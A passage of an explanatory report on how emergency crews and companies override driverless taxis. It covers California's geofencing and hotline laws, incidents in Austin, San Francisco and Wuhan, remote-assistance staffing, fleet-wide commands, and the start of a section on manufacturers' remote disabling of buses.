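5. The cars inside drive out, if the road is clear.

The law sets no time limit for the last two steps and does not require the manufacturer to confirm that the area is empty. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis*, an unsigned article from July 2026, wrongly describes 120 seconds as the time cars have to clear the zone.

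A manufacturer can meet the two-minute deadline for issuing its direction even if its car has already driven through the emergency scene. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car covers 11.2 metres a second, or about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. Suppose firefighters need a zone 200 metres across, and a driverless car is one kilometre away and heading for it when the message arrives. The car reaches the edge after about 90 seconds and, if nothing blocks it, comes out on the other side 18 seconds later, when the manufacturer still has 12 seconds to issue its direction.

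If the manufacturer instead relays the message in ten seconds, the car has travelled only about 110 metres and has almost 900 metres left to turn off. The benefit therefore depends on companies acting much faster than the law requires, which they could do by processing messages automatically. In an emergency that lasts hours, a two-minute delay at the start matters less because the boundary still keeps later cars away.

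Setting a geofence quickly does little for a car that is already stuck. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reported that several driverless cars stalled in traffic on 4 July 2026, even though San Francisco had a planned geofence for its fireworks.

Nobody appears to have documented a use of the emergency message since the law took effect. The article in Live in the Future, a weak source, reported that no official had sent one by late July 2026. The law does not require anyone to publish the messages, so some may have gone unreported. How quickly manufacturers respond in practice is therefore unknown.

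Another Californian law will fine companies from July 2028 if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. This law covers trapped cars, which the two-minute rule leaves out, but half an hour is far too long for an ambulance to wait.

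## How police and firefighters override a driverless car at the scene

A fire crew that finds a driverless car blocking the street usually has to contact an employee of the car's company, who may be in another state or country. The crew can then ask the employee to move the car or let someone at the scene drive it.

### From flashing lights to the driver's seat

Ideally the car gets out of the way without an override. According to an older Waymo guide for its Chrysler minivans in Phoenix, quoted by the Sun Journal, the car identifies police and emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights. If one is behind it with lights flashing, the car pulls over once it finds a safe place. It can then unlock its doors and lower its windows so Waymo's staff can speak to the officers. Waymo has also trained its cars to respond to an officer directing traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Is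 Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*.

If the car instead blocks a street that a fire engine needs, the crew has to consider, before anyone walks in front of it, whether it might drive off. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, they should assume that the car is driving itself unless its hazard lights are flashing rapidly. For Waymo's minivans, 9to5Google (2019) reported that the precaution was to keep at least one door open until someone had disconnected the power or switched the car to manual. The open door acts as an interlock that an official can use without calling anyone.

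The official has to contact the company to do more than hold the car still. A bulletin from the Culver City Police Department (2024) in California gives two ways to reach Waymo. An officer can ring a toll-free number and identify the car by its licence plate or location, or press any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which starts a call from inside the car. Either way, officers identify themselves and ask the Waymo representative to authorise manual mode, and pressing a disengage button does not give them control until the company agrees.

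According to Waymo's guide to its Jaguar cars, the Remote Assistance team, which normally helps cars through confusing situations, hands communication with emergency officials over to a team called Event Response. That team confirms that the car will stay where it is and talks the official through disengaging the system, disconnecting the power or taking the wheel. A third team, Roadside Assistance, travels to the scene and can move the car.

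The encounter can then end in one of three ways:

- The official disables the car. This makes it safe to work around, but leaves it blocking the road.
- A remote worker sends the car guidance or a new task, and its software drives it away. This works only if the software can carry out the manoeuvre.
- The official takes over and drives. This requires a car with manual controls that still runs. According to the Culver City bulletin, a Waymo car loses its electric drive when an airbag deploys, so after a serious crash it will probably need a tow.

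Other companies' cars require different methods. In Nevada, Motional, which fits its system to Hyundai cars, has an employee ride in the front seat or follow directly behind in a second car. Police and firefighters contact that employee first (Motional, 2026). The employee can respond without a telephone call, but the company has to pay someone to accompany every car.

Amazon's Zoox builds a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, so an official cannot get in and drive it. Its plan for emergency crews (Zoox, 2025) includes a telephone number and instructions for removing the vehicle from the road. Crews should assume that anyone inside is only a passenger. At a training session in Las Vegas in 2025, firefighters and police learned that they could not yet shut the vehicle off by hand, though Zoox was working on a way to do this. Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*,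 which summarises a Washington Post report, adds that the vehicle weighs nearly 6,000 pounds (2,700 kilograms) and that pulling it is better than pushing it.

### The 30-second answer

California has regulated these calls since 1 July 2026, under the same law that created the emergency geofencing message. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a company must run a free emergency phone line whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that connects an official beside it to a person within 30 seconds.

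The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicles, which rules out a call centre that only takes messages. That person must also be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because these options are joined by "or", a company could argue that it complies even if it cannot move a car remotely.

If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. The law does not require every car to have one. The company's duty does not extend to paramedics, although they may use the telephone line and the voice device. A company can let an ambulance crew drive its car, but the crew has no clear right to demand this.

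The 30-second limit covers only the time until someone answers. The law sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company could comply while a fire engine waits for several minutes. To enforce these duties, the DMV must refuse to renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it fully complies.

### Two minutes in Austin

The mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows how long an override can take when the company responds quickly. The shooting killed three people and injured 14, according to Futurism's *Immovable Object*. A Waymo car collecting a passenger nearby attempted a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pieced together what followed from a bystander's video:

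- As the video begins, the car is blocking the road and people are shouting at it to move.
- After about 30 seconds, a police officer arrives and scans a code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo.
- After about a minute, he gains access and climbs into the front seat.
- After nearly two minutes, having disengaged the system with Waymo's help, he has driven the car into a parking garage.

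Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. By the time the officer cleared the road, the ambulance had backed out and taken another route. Police said the delay had no serious consequences.

The officer got into the car within about half a minute of trying to contact Waymo, so the company's response would probably have satisfied California's rule if it had applied in Texas. The ambulance still had to take another route. The officer was following the procedure in Waymo's training guide, and someone without that training might have taken longer.

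After the incident, a spokesperson for the local ambulance service told Axios that its crews are trained to manage driverless vehicles that stop responding, but Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called it "an unacceptable operational failure". He argued that a system that cannot handle sirens should stay off the road until its maker proves that it can. The override worked about as well as anyone could expect, but it took up a police officer's time at a mass shooting, and he needed it only because the car had failed to move by itself.

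### How encounters go wrong

An override can help only if someone notices the problem and has time to act. In late 2025 a Waymo car in Hollywood drove past emergency flares into a street that the Los Angeles Fire Department had closed. *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California*, an article in the partisan Western Journal that relays a local television report, says at least one passenger appeared to be inside. Witnesses said the car stayed for about ten minutes before it turned round and left. A firefighter handling a hose may be unable to phone the company in that time.

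Similar failures have continued in California and elsewhere since the state's rules took effect. On 14 September 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin blocked a fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. Its headline reports that a human supervisor had to intervene. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reported that a Waymo car in San Francisco had tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Neither report shows how quickly anyone reached the company.

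Emergency staff sometimes cannot reach the company quickly. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which stalled Waymo cars across the city, an emergency department employee called Waymo and waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the department, told a city hearing that the wait was nearly an hour, according to Futurism. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, writes of dispatchers facing "waits of up to 53 minutes". One call is weak evidence of a typical wait, but this one came when many people needed help at once, which is when an emergency line matters most.

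San Francisco's officials took the complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, at a private meeting that Austin's officials also attended. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises a Wired report on the meeting, though it wrongly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco. Carroll told the regulators that she was seeing "backsliding" on problems that had improved. Officials also said that connecting had taken up to three minutes in some incidents. Waymo told Wired that it had contacted San Francisco's officials about clearer lines of communication.

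In other cases the company is in contact with the emergency services but cannot move the car itself. During a grass fire near Redwood City, California, in August 2025, the highway patrol turned drivers round and sent them back along the motorway against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo employee rang the emergency services about a car with a passenger inside and said that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around", according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. The employee wanted officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger.

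A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to a release from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo's remote assistants advise the car's software but do not steer, so if the software cannot perform a manoeuvre, as it could not on the motorway, someone has to get in and drive it.

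Remote workers can also give a car the wrong advice. In Austin, one mistakenly authorised a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was picking up children, according to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, an Italian summary of TechCrunch's findings. An official at the scene may understand a hazard better than a remote worker watching through the car's cameras.

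### Counting the failures

TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters took control of a Waymo car and moved it during an emergency, including those in Austin and near Redwood City. The count includes only the cases that the reporters could identify.

An older, larger set of records comes from San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes fire department memos from when Waymo shared the city with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The memos document at least 68 times that driverless cars interfered with emergency crews or otherwise alarmed them. Some cars forced fire engines to detour, some parked in front of fire stations, and a couple of Cruise cars drove over hoses.

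Neither count can be turned into a failure rate, because nobody appears to have published the number of times a driverless car met an emergency crew and moved aside. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in 2026, according to Libero, but most rides never come near an emergency, so comparing the six takeovers with that figure makes them look rarer than they are at emergency scenes. A fair measure would compare the failures with all encounters at emergency scenes and record how long each one lasted.

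Waymo publicly defends itself mainly by pointing to its training for emergency workers. It says it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person, at over 150 agencies. It also offers an online course of about half an hour on how to recognise a Waymo car, turn off its autonomous mode, disconnect the battery and cut into the bodywork safely.

At the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo representative said that about 1,000 of the city's emergency workers had taken the online training. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, replied that the company still expects "our first responders to do roadside assistance", according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*. Training probably shortens an override like the one in Austin, but it also makes recovering a private company's cars a routine part of the job for police and firefighters.

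Staffing affects how many calls the company can handle at once. Axios reported in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time. Half the assistants work in the Philippines, although the team that deals with police and collisions is in the United States.

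### A warning from the federal regulator

On 8 July 2026, a week after California's 30-second rule took effect, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

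Morrison called this "a functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" that developers can leave for later. He noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. He was criticizing the driving software, so a faster telephone line would not resolve his complaint. In the letter, he did not name a company, say how many incidents NHTSA had found, or set a deadline for developers to fix the problem.

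Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings with the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Neither the agency nor the companies appear to have published what they said at those meetings. Waymo, which Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described as the obvious target of the letter, declined to comment. Axios also reported that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does over similar concerns, and that it was unclear how the agency would penalise a company. Morrison warned, however, that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety problems unsolved.

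Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that would go further. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (H.R. 10033) would require standard emergency guides and a 24-hour hotline. It would also give NHTSA two years to issue a rule setting minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency crews. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the current Congress is unlikely to act on the bill (*California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, Legal 500, 2026).

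### California's next law

California has already gone beyond the 30-second rule. On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, the law that introduces fines from July 2028 for blocking emergency crews. Its main addition is that the company must send a "local incident technician" to the scene immediately after a crash, an obstruction or a request from an emergency official. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it. This shifts some of the recovery work back to the company, though the police may still arrive first.

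Senator Dave Cortese's original draft, from March, required technicians to arrive within ten minutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Driverless vehicle companies called this infeasible because some California highways have more than 60 miles (97 kilometres) between exits and the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. An amendment described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* changed the target to 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The signed law has no fixed arrival time. Instead, the DMV must adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

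Legislators also changed the staffing rule, which in the March draft required one remote worker for every three driverless taxis. An amendment relaxed this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty under the first ratio and 600 under the second, compared with Waymo's 70. The signed law instead requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. This suits the problem better, because a fixed ratio wastes staff on quiet days and could still be too low in a city-wide emergency. But someone has to estimate that largest number, and a company has an interest in keeping its estimate low.

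The March draft would have required both remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States. The signed law requires this of remote drivers. Waymo says its remote assistants do not drive, so the rule may not affect its staff in the Philippines.

The fine for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes is up to $10,000 per vehicle, and a city or county has to sue for it. The March draft had allowed a $10,000 penalty for obstructing emergency operations for any length of time. The final 30-minute threshold would exclude the earlier incidents in Austin (under three minutes) and Hollywood (about ten minutes). The incident near Redwood City might fall on either side, because the car took about 30 minutes to move.

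The threshold gives a technician time to get through traffic, and it avoids punishing a company for a car that fire engines have boxed in. Publicity may put more pressure on companies than the fines do. Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions, requests from emergency officials and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summaries for each manufacturer. Those figures should make companies easier to compare, but they will not show how often cars yield without trouble unless the DMV asks for that too.

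The law also expands the definition of emergency officials to include public traffic and parking enforcement staff. The state commission that sets police training standards will review the companies' instructions for manual override. Until then, the companies write these instructions themselves.

### A key or a telephone call

Police and firefighters usually have to go through the company to take control of a driverless car, whereas a firefighter with a key can take over a lift without asking anyone.

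| | Lift with in-car operation | Waymo car with manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the official needs | The firefighters' key | A telephone or the car's own call link |
| Who has to agree | Nobody | A Waymo representative, who authorises manual mode |
| What can cause delay | A missing key or a fault in the lift | An unanswered call, a lost connection or a fault in the car |
| Where the machine can then go | Up and down its shaft | Anywhere the official drives it |

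The last row helps explain why car companies prefer a call. A thief with a common key for driverless taxis could drive off with any car in the fleet, whereas a stolen lift key only lets the thief ride inside one building at a time. A call also lets the company check who is asking and warn the official about a passenger. In Austin, a key might have saved the officer about half a minute at the door and part of the minute he spent disengaging the system. It could have saved far more time during the San Francisco power cut.

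These concerns apply much less to a control that can only stop the vehicle, because a stranger could use it to strand the vehicle but not to drive it away. Kodiak, which makes driving systems for lorries, puts an "off" switch in a box on the driver's side of the cab. An official can flip it to immobilise the lorry without waiting for authorisation, and amber beacons flash while the lorry is immobilised. When the official has finished, Kodiak's command centre gives instructions for releasing the lorry.

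The ambulance crew in Austin needed a stopped car to move, so a local stop switch would not have helped. For vehicles without manual controls, California's 2028 law offers three options. A remote worker must be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that officials can move it, make it move as they direct, or turn it off until an official directs otherwise. Under the third option, the official rather than the company decides when the vehicle may move again. All three depend on the remote worker, so a fire crew that cannot contact that worker may be unable even to push the vehicle aside.

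## Fleet-wide commands and mass stoppages

The remote staff a fire crew calls about one car also support the rest of the fleet. They normally handle cars one at a time, but if hundreds of cars have the same problem at once, the company needs commands that reach all of them.

### Commands to a whole fleet

A company that runs driverless taxis can do several things to all its cars at once:

- Pause the service, so that nobody can book a ride. The cars keep driving until they have parked or returned to a depot.
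- Bar an area by changing the geofence.
- Tell the cars to park, or send them to a depot.
- Give their software new information, such as which districts have lost power.
- Install new software.

A pause, a new boundary or an order to park can take effect within minutes. New software takes longer because engineers have to write and test it, but it can correct a mistake in how the cars drive.

In the United States, a software update that corrects a safety defect counts as a safety recall. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA and fix it for free. The word "recall" dates from when owners had to take their cars back to a dealer, but a driverless taxi company can update its own fleet without the public noticing. Waymo has issued a software recall over cars that did not stop for school buses, according to ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026).

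A software error in one car can affect the whole fleet, as an earlier Waymo recall shows. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated its cars before filing the recall in February 2024.

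### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person sends advice or permission while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person controls steering and speed directly. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of the two they used, and most said they used only remote assistance.

In an example from Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends its staff a proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. The software then checks the road again and rejects the manoeuvre if something is in the way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the role to that of a dispatcher who advises a human lorry driver.

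Tesla is the exception because its staff can take direct control as a last resort, when the car is stopped or barely moving, and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They can also move the car a short distance, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

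| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where the staff work | What the vehicle should do without an answer or a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | No answer given |
| Motional | No | Nevada | Move to a safe position, or stay in one, and stop |
| Nuro | No | United States | Come to a safe state |
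| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | No answer given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Drive on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | No | Several US centres | Pull over by itself |

Of the seven companies, only Waymo published how many staff it has on duty, about 70 for more than 3,000 cars. They can serve that many cars because they don't watch them continuously. A car sends a request, the system passes it to a free agent with the right certification, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves most requests itself before anyone replies.

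Outsiders cannot check whether 70 is enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but this does not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

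The senator's report also criticises Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and staff there, compared with 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car covers 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit and 8.7 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h), which is a good reason for a low limit.

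The report acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay in remote assistance would have to be to be dangerous. An extra tenth of a second hardly makes a difference when a car is waiting at a junction. The report's stronger objection is that agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence, although Waymo says it trains them in American road rules.

### The San Francisco power cut

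On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic signals. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars.

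In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

- From about noon, cars met dark traffic lights but had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to send some cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
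- At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.
- The next day it resumed service, except where the power was still off.

The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but one car that waits in a junction can hold up everyone behind it, and the queue can block the next junction.

The same surge delayed answers on the emergency line, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Besides the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, city staff had to call repeatedly, making 31 calls in all, the head of emergency management said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation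 fire.

The city itself could not pause Waymo's fleet. Mayor Daniel Lurie instead texted the company's chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of cars blocking traffic, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo took 55 minutes to do so, by its own account. An earlier pause would have kept more cars from entering the dark districts, but the cars already waiting at junctions would still have needed an answer or a way to continue without one.

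### How many cars stopped

Public accounts of the power cut differ on how many robotaxis stalled. SFCTA puts the number at over 1,500, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee refers to "thousands".

Waymo said in its filing that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they could not proceed without outside help. The figure of 1,500 is therefore almost certainly a count of stops, including repeat stops by the same cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages.

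The counts of cars that people had to move agree much more closely. Waymo says the car drove on by itself in over 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 where it did not. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two more, for a total of 64.

Waymo's count may overstate the problem because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and retrievals of cars parked out of the way. But it omits everything after 11 p.m., and disruption continued overnight. The 96% figure also does not distinguish a car that moved after three minutes from one that blocked a junction for an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

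### Why the queue grew

A surge of requests can overwhelm remote staff. If 1,000 requests arrive evenly over 10 minutes and each takes an agent 2 minutes, the company needs 200 agents to keep up (2,000 minutes of work ÷ 10 minutes). With 70 agents, clearing the queue takes about 29 minutes (2,000 ÷ 70), and the car that sends the last request waits nearly 19 minutes for an agent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

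| Assumed requests in 10 minutes | Assumed time for each | Agents needed to keep up | Time for 70 agents to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 200 | About 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 100 | About 14 minutes |
| 350 | 2 minutes | 70 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 17 | 10 minutes, with no queue |

The last row is closest to Waymo's claim that exchanges usually take seconds. At that speed, 70 agents would have coped easily, so in December either there were far more requests, or each took much longer, or few agents were free and certified to answer them. Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine which. Its total of 70 agents also dates from February 2026 and covers every city it serves.

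At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on workers in the Philippines during an emergency. A Waymo manager replied that the workers' location had no effect on the outcome. He was probably right, because the published delay of a tenth of a second cannot explain a wait of many minutes. The number of agents available is a better reason for concern.

Hiring more people to prepare for a rare event is expensive. In the calculation, cutting requests from 1,000 to 350 removes the queue as effectively as raising the staff from 70 to 200. Waymo's main changes after the power cut focus on reducing requests. Its staff can now mark a district as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in those requests also triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner.

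Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its emergency-line staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It did not say how many people it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that.

### Out of charge on the fourth of July

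The changes for power cuts could not prevent the next big stoppage in San Francisco, because it had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic and unplanned road closures trapped Waymo cars among crowds driving to see fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of the Waymo cars ran out of battery and needed a tow, according to ALT 98.7.

KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported dozens of stalled cars across the city. The Frisc described long lines of Waymo cars holding up other cars, shuttles and city buses.

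Most of a company's remote commands do not work on a car with a flat battery. Staff cannot advise the car or send it to a depot, and the tow truck has to get through the same traffic. To be useful, a fleet-wide command has to be sent earlier, while the cars still have enough charge to leave and a clear road out. A stationary car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so the company has to allow for hours of waiting when it decides which cars to send to a large event.

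It is unclear whether any official sent Waymo an emergency geofencing message that night. The law had been in force for only three days, so Waymo may not yet have had to supply what officials need to send one. Live in the Future reported that no messages had been sent by late July, which would include the night of the fireworks, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. At best, a message would have kept more cars from arriving.

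### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs the Apollo Go driverless taxis in Wuhan. At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, the city's police began to receive reports that these cars were blocking roads (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Baidu had just over 500 driverless cars in the city (TechRadar, *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*), so roughly one in five stopped.

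This stoppage was more dangerous than the San Francisco power cut because of where the cars stopped. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) describes cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Some passengers waited for hours, one of them on an elevated road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind, though nobody reported an injury.

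The police said only that the cause was a "system failure". Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that central cloud systems make whole fleets vulnerable to one fault. That could explain why so many cars stopped on the same evening, but the police statement does not confirm it. China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

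### What a car should do when nobody answers

Designers have to decide in advance how long a car should wait for help and what it should do after that. Waiting in place avoids collisions caused by wrong decisions, and it works well if someone answers within seconds. In San Francisco, cars waiting for help contributed to gridlock. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed, so some of the waiting cars may not have needed an answer.

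A car could instead wait for a fixed time and then treat the missing answer as a lost connection. Waymo's cars already respond to a lost connection by driving on until they find a place to pull over. In December the connection was apparently working but the agents were busy, so that rule may never have applied, although the effect on the cars and the traffic behind them was much the same as if the connection had been lost. Aurora avoids this gap by requiring its lorries to reach safety if an agent fails to respond "for whatever reason".

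Pulling over needs free space at the kerb, which a crowded street may not have. A vehicle in the middle lane of a ring road must also change lanes, which its software cannot do safely if it has lost track of its surroundings. The senator's report similarly criticises the companies for assuming that a vehicle can always reach safety without the guidance it requested.

The right response therefore depends on the question. At a dark traffic light, the car can follow the four-way-stop rule, as human drivers do. If it cannot tell whether a street is flooded, it should stay out and turn round if it can. If a fault keeps its sensors from working properly, stopping where it is may be the least bad choice, with its hazard lights on and a person on the way.

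Only the control centre can detect that hundreds of cars have sent the same question, and it can then stop sending cars into the area before its staff fall behind. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary, but its letter gives no example of this working in a city-wide emergency.

### One fix for every car, one fault in every car

The best argument for central control is that a company can use one car's mistake to improve all its cars. After the collisions in Phoenix, Waymo corrected its whole fleet, including cars that had never encountered a badly towed pickup. Nobody could retrain every human taxi driver in a city within a few weeks. A company can also take hundreds of cars off the road with one decision, whereas a mayor has to persuade human drivers to stay at home.

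Cars that share software, staff and depots can fail together. Suppose a city has 800 taxis with human drivers, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down on any night, independently of the others. About eight will break down on a typical night. Now suppose the city has 800 driverless taxis that depend on one system, which fails on 1% of nights and stops them all. The average is still eight a night, but now all 800 stop at once, about once every 100 nights. A towing service with enough trucks for eight breakdowns a night would have far too few for 800.

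These numbers are invented, but they show why a good average safety record is a poor guide to the risk of a mass stoppage. They also show the limits of a back-up like Waymo's, which can transfer work to another centre if one fails. That helps when a building loses power, but not when every centre is already busy.

Companies can reduce the risk by installing new software on a few cars first and watching for faults before updating the rest. The remaining cars then keep the old defect for longer, which is hard to accept if the defect involves school buses. Companies can also let each car handle common failures, such as a dark traffic light, without the network or a remote worker. Central commands would then still improve the fleet's driving, but losing contact with the centre would not stop every car.

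## Remote disabling by manufacturers and the security of override channels

Makers of buses, trains, tractors and solar equipment can keep control over machines they have already sold, similar to the control a driverless taxi company normally has over its own fleet. The buyer may learn of this only when a machine stops.

### How a maker keeps control after the sale

A maker can keep this power in several ways, and one machine may have more than one of them:

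- **An update channel.** The machine accepts new software from the maker. Whoever writes that software can change what the machine does, including whether it starts.
- **A cellular link.** A modem with a SIM card connects the machine to the maker, usually to report faults. If the modem also connects to the motor or battery controls, the maker may be able to send them commands.
- **A subscription check.** The machine contacts the maker's server to confirm that the owner has paid or has permission. A refusal switches off a function, and in some designs so does a missing answer.
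- **A lock in the code.** The software stops the machine on a certain date, in a certain place or after a certain time.

A lock written into a machine's code works without a network connection, so unplugging the modem does not remove it. It can also go unnoticed for years if the condition that triggers it never occurs.

### A possible shutdown in Oslo

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. The cameras on both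 buses were not connected to the internet.

Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that anyone had done so, either in the test or in service. Some press reports went further. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet's claim that 850 buses in Norway could be stopped from China.

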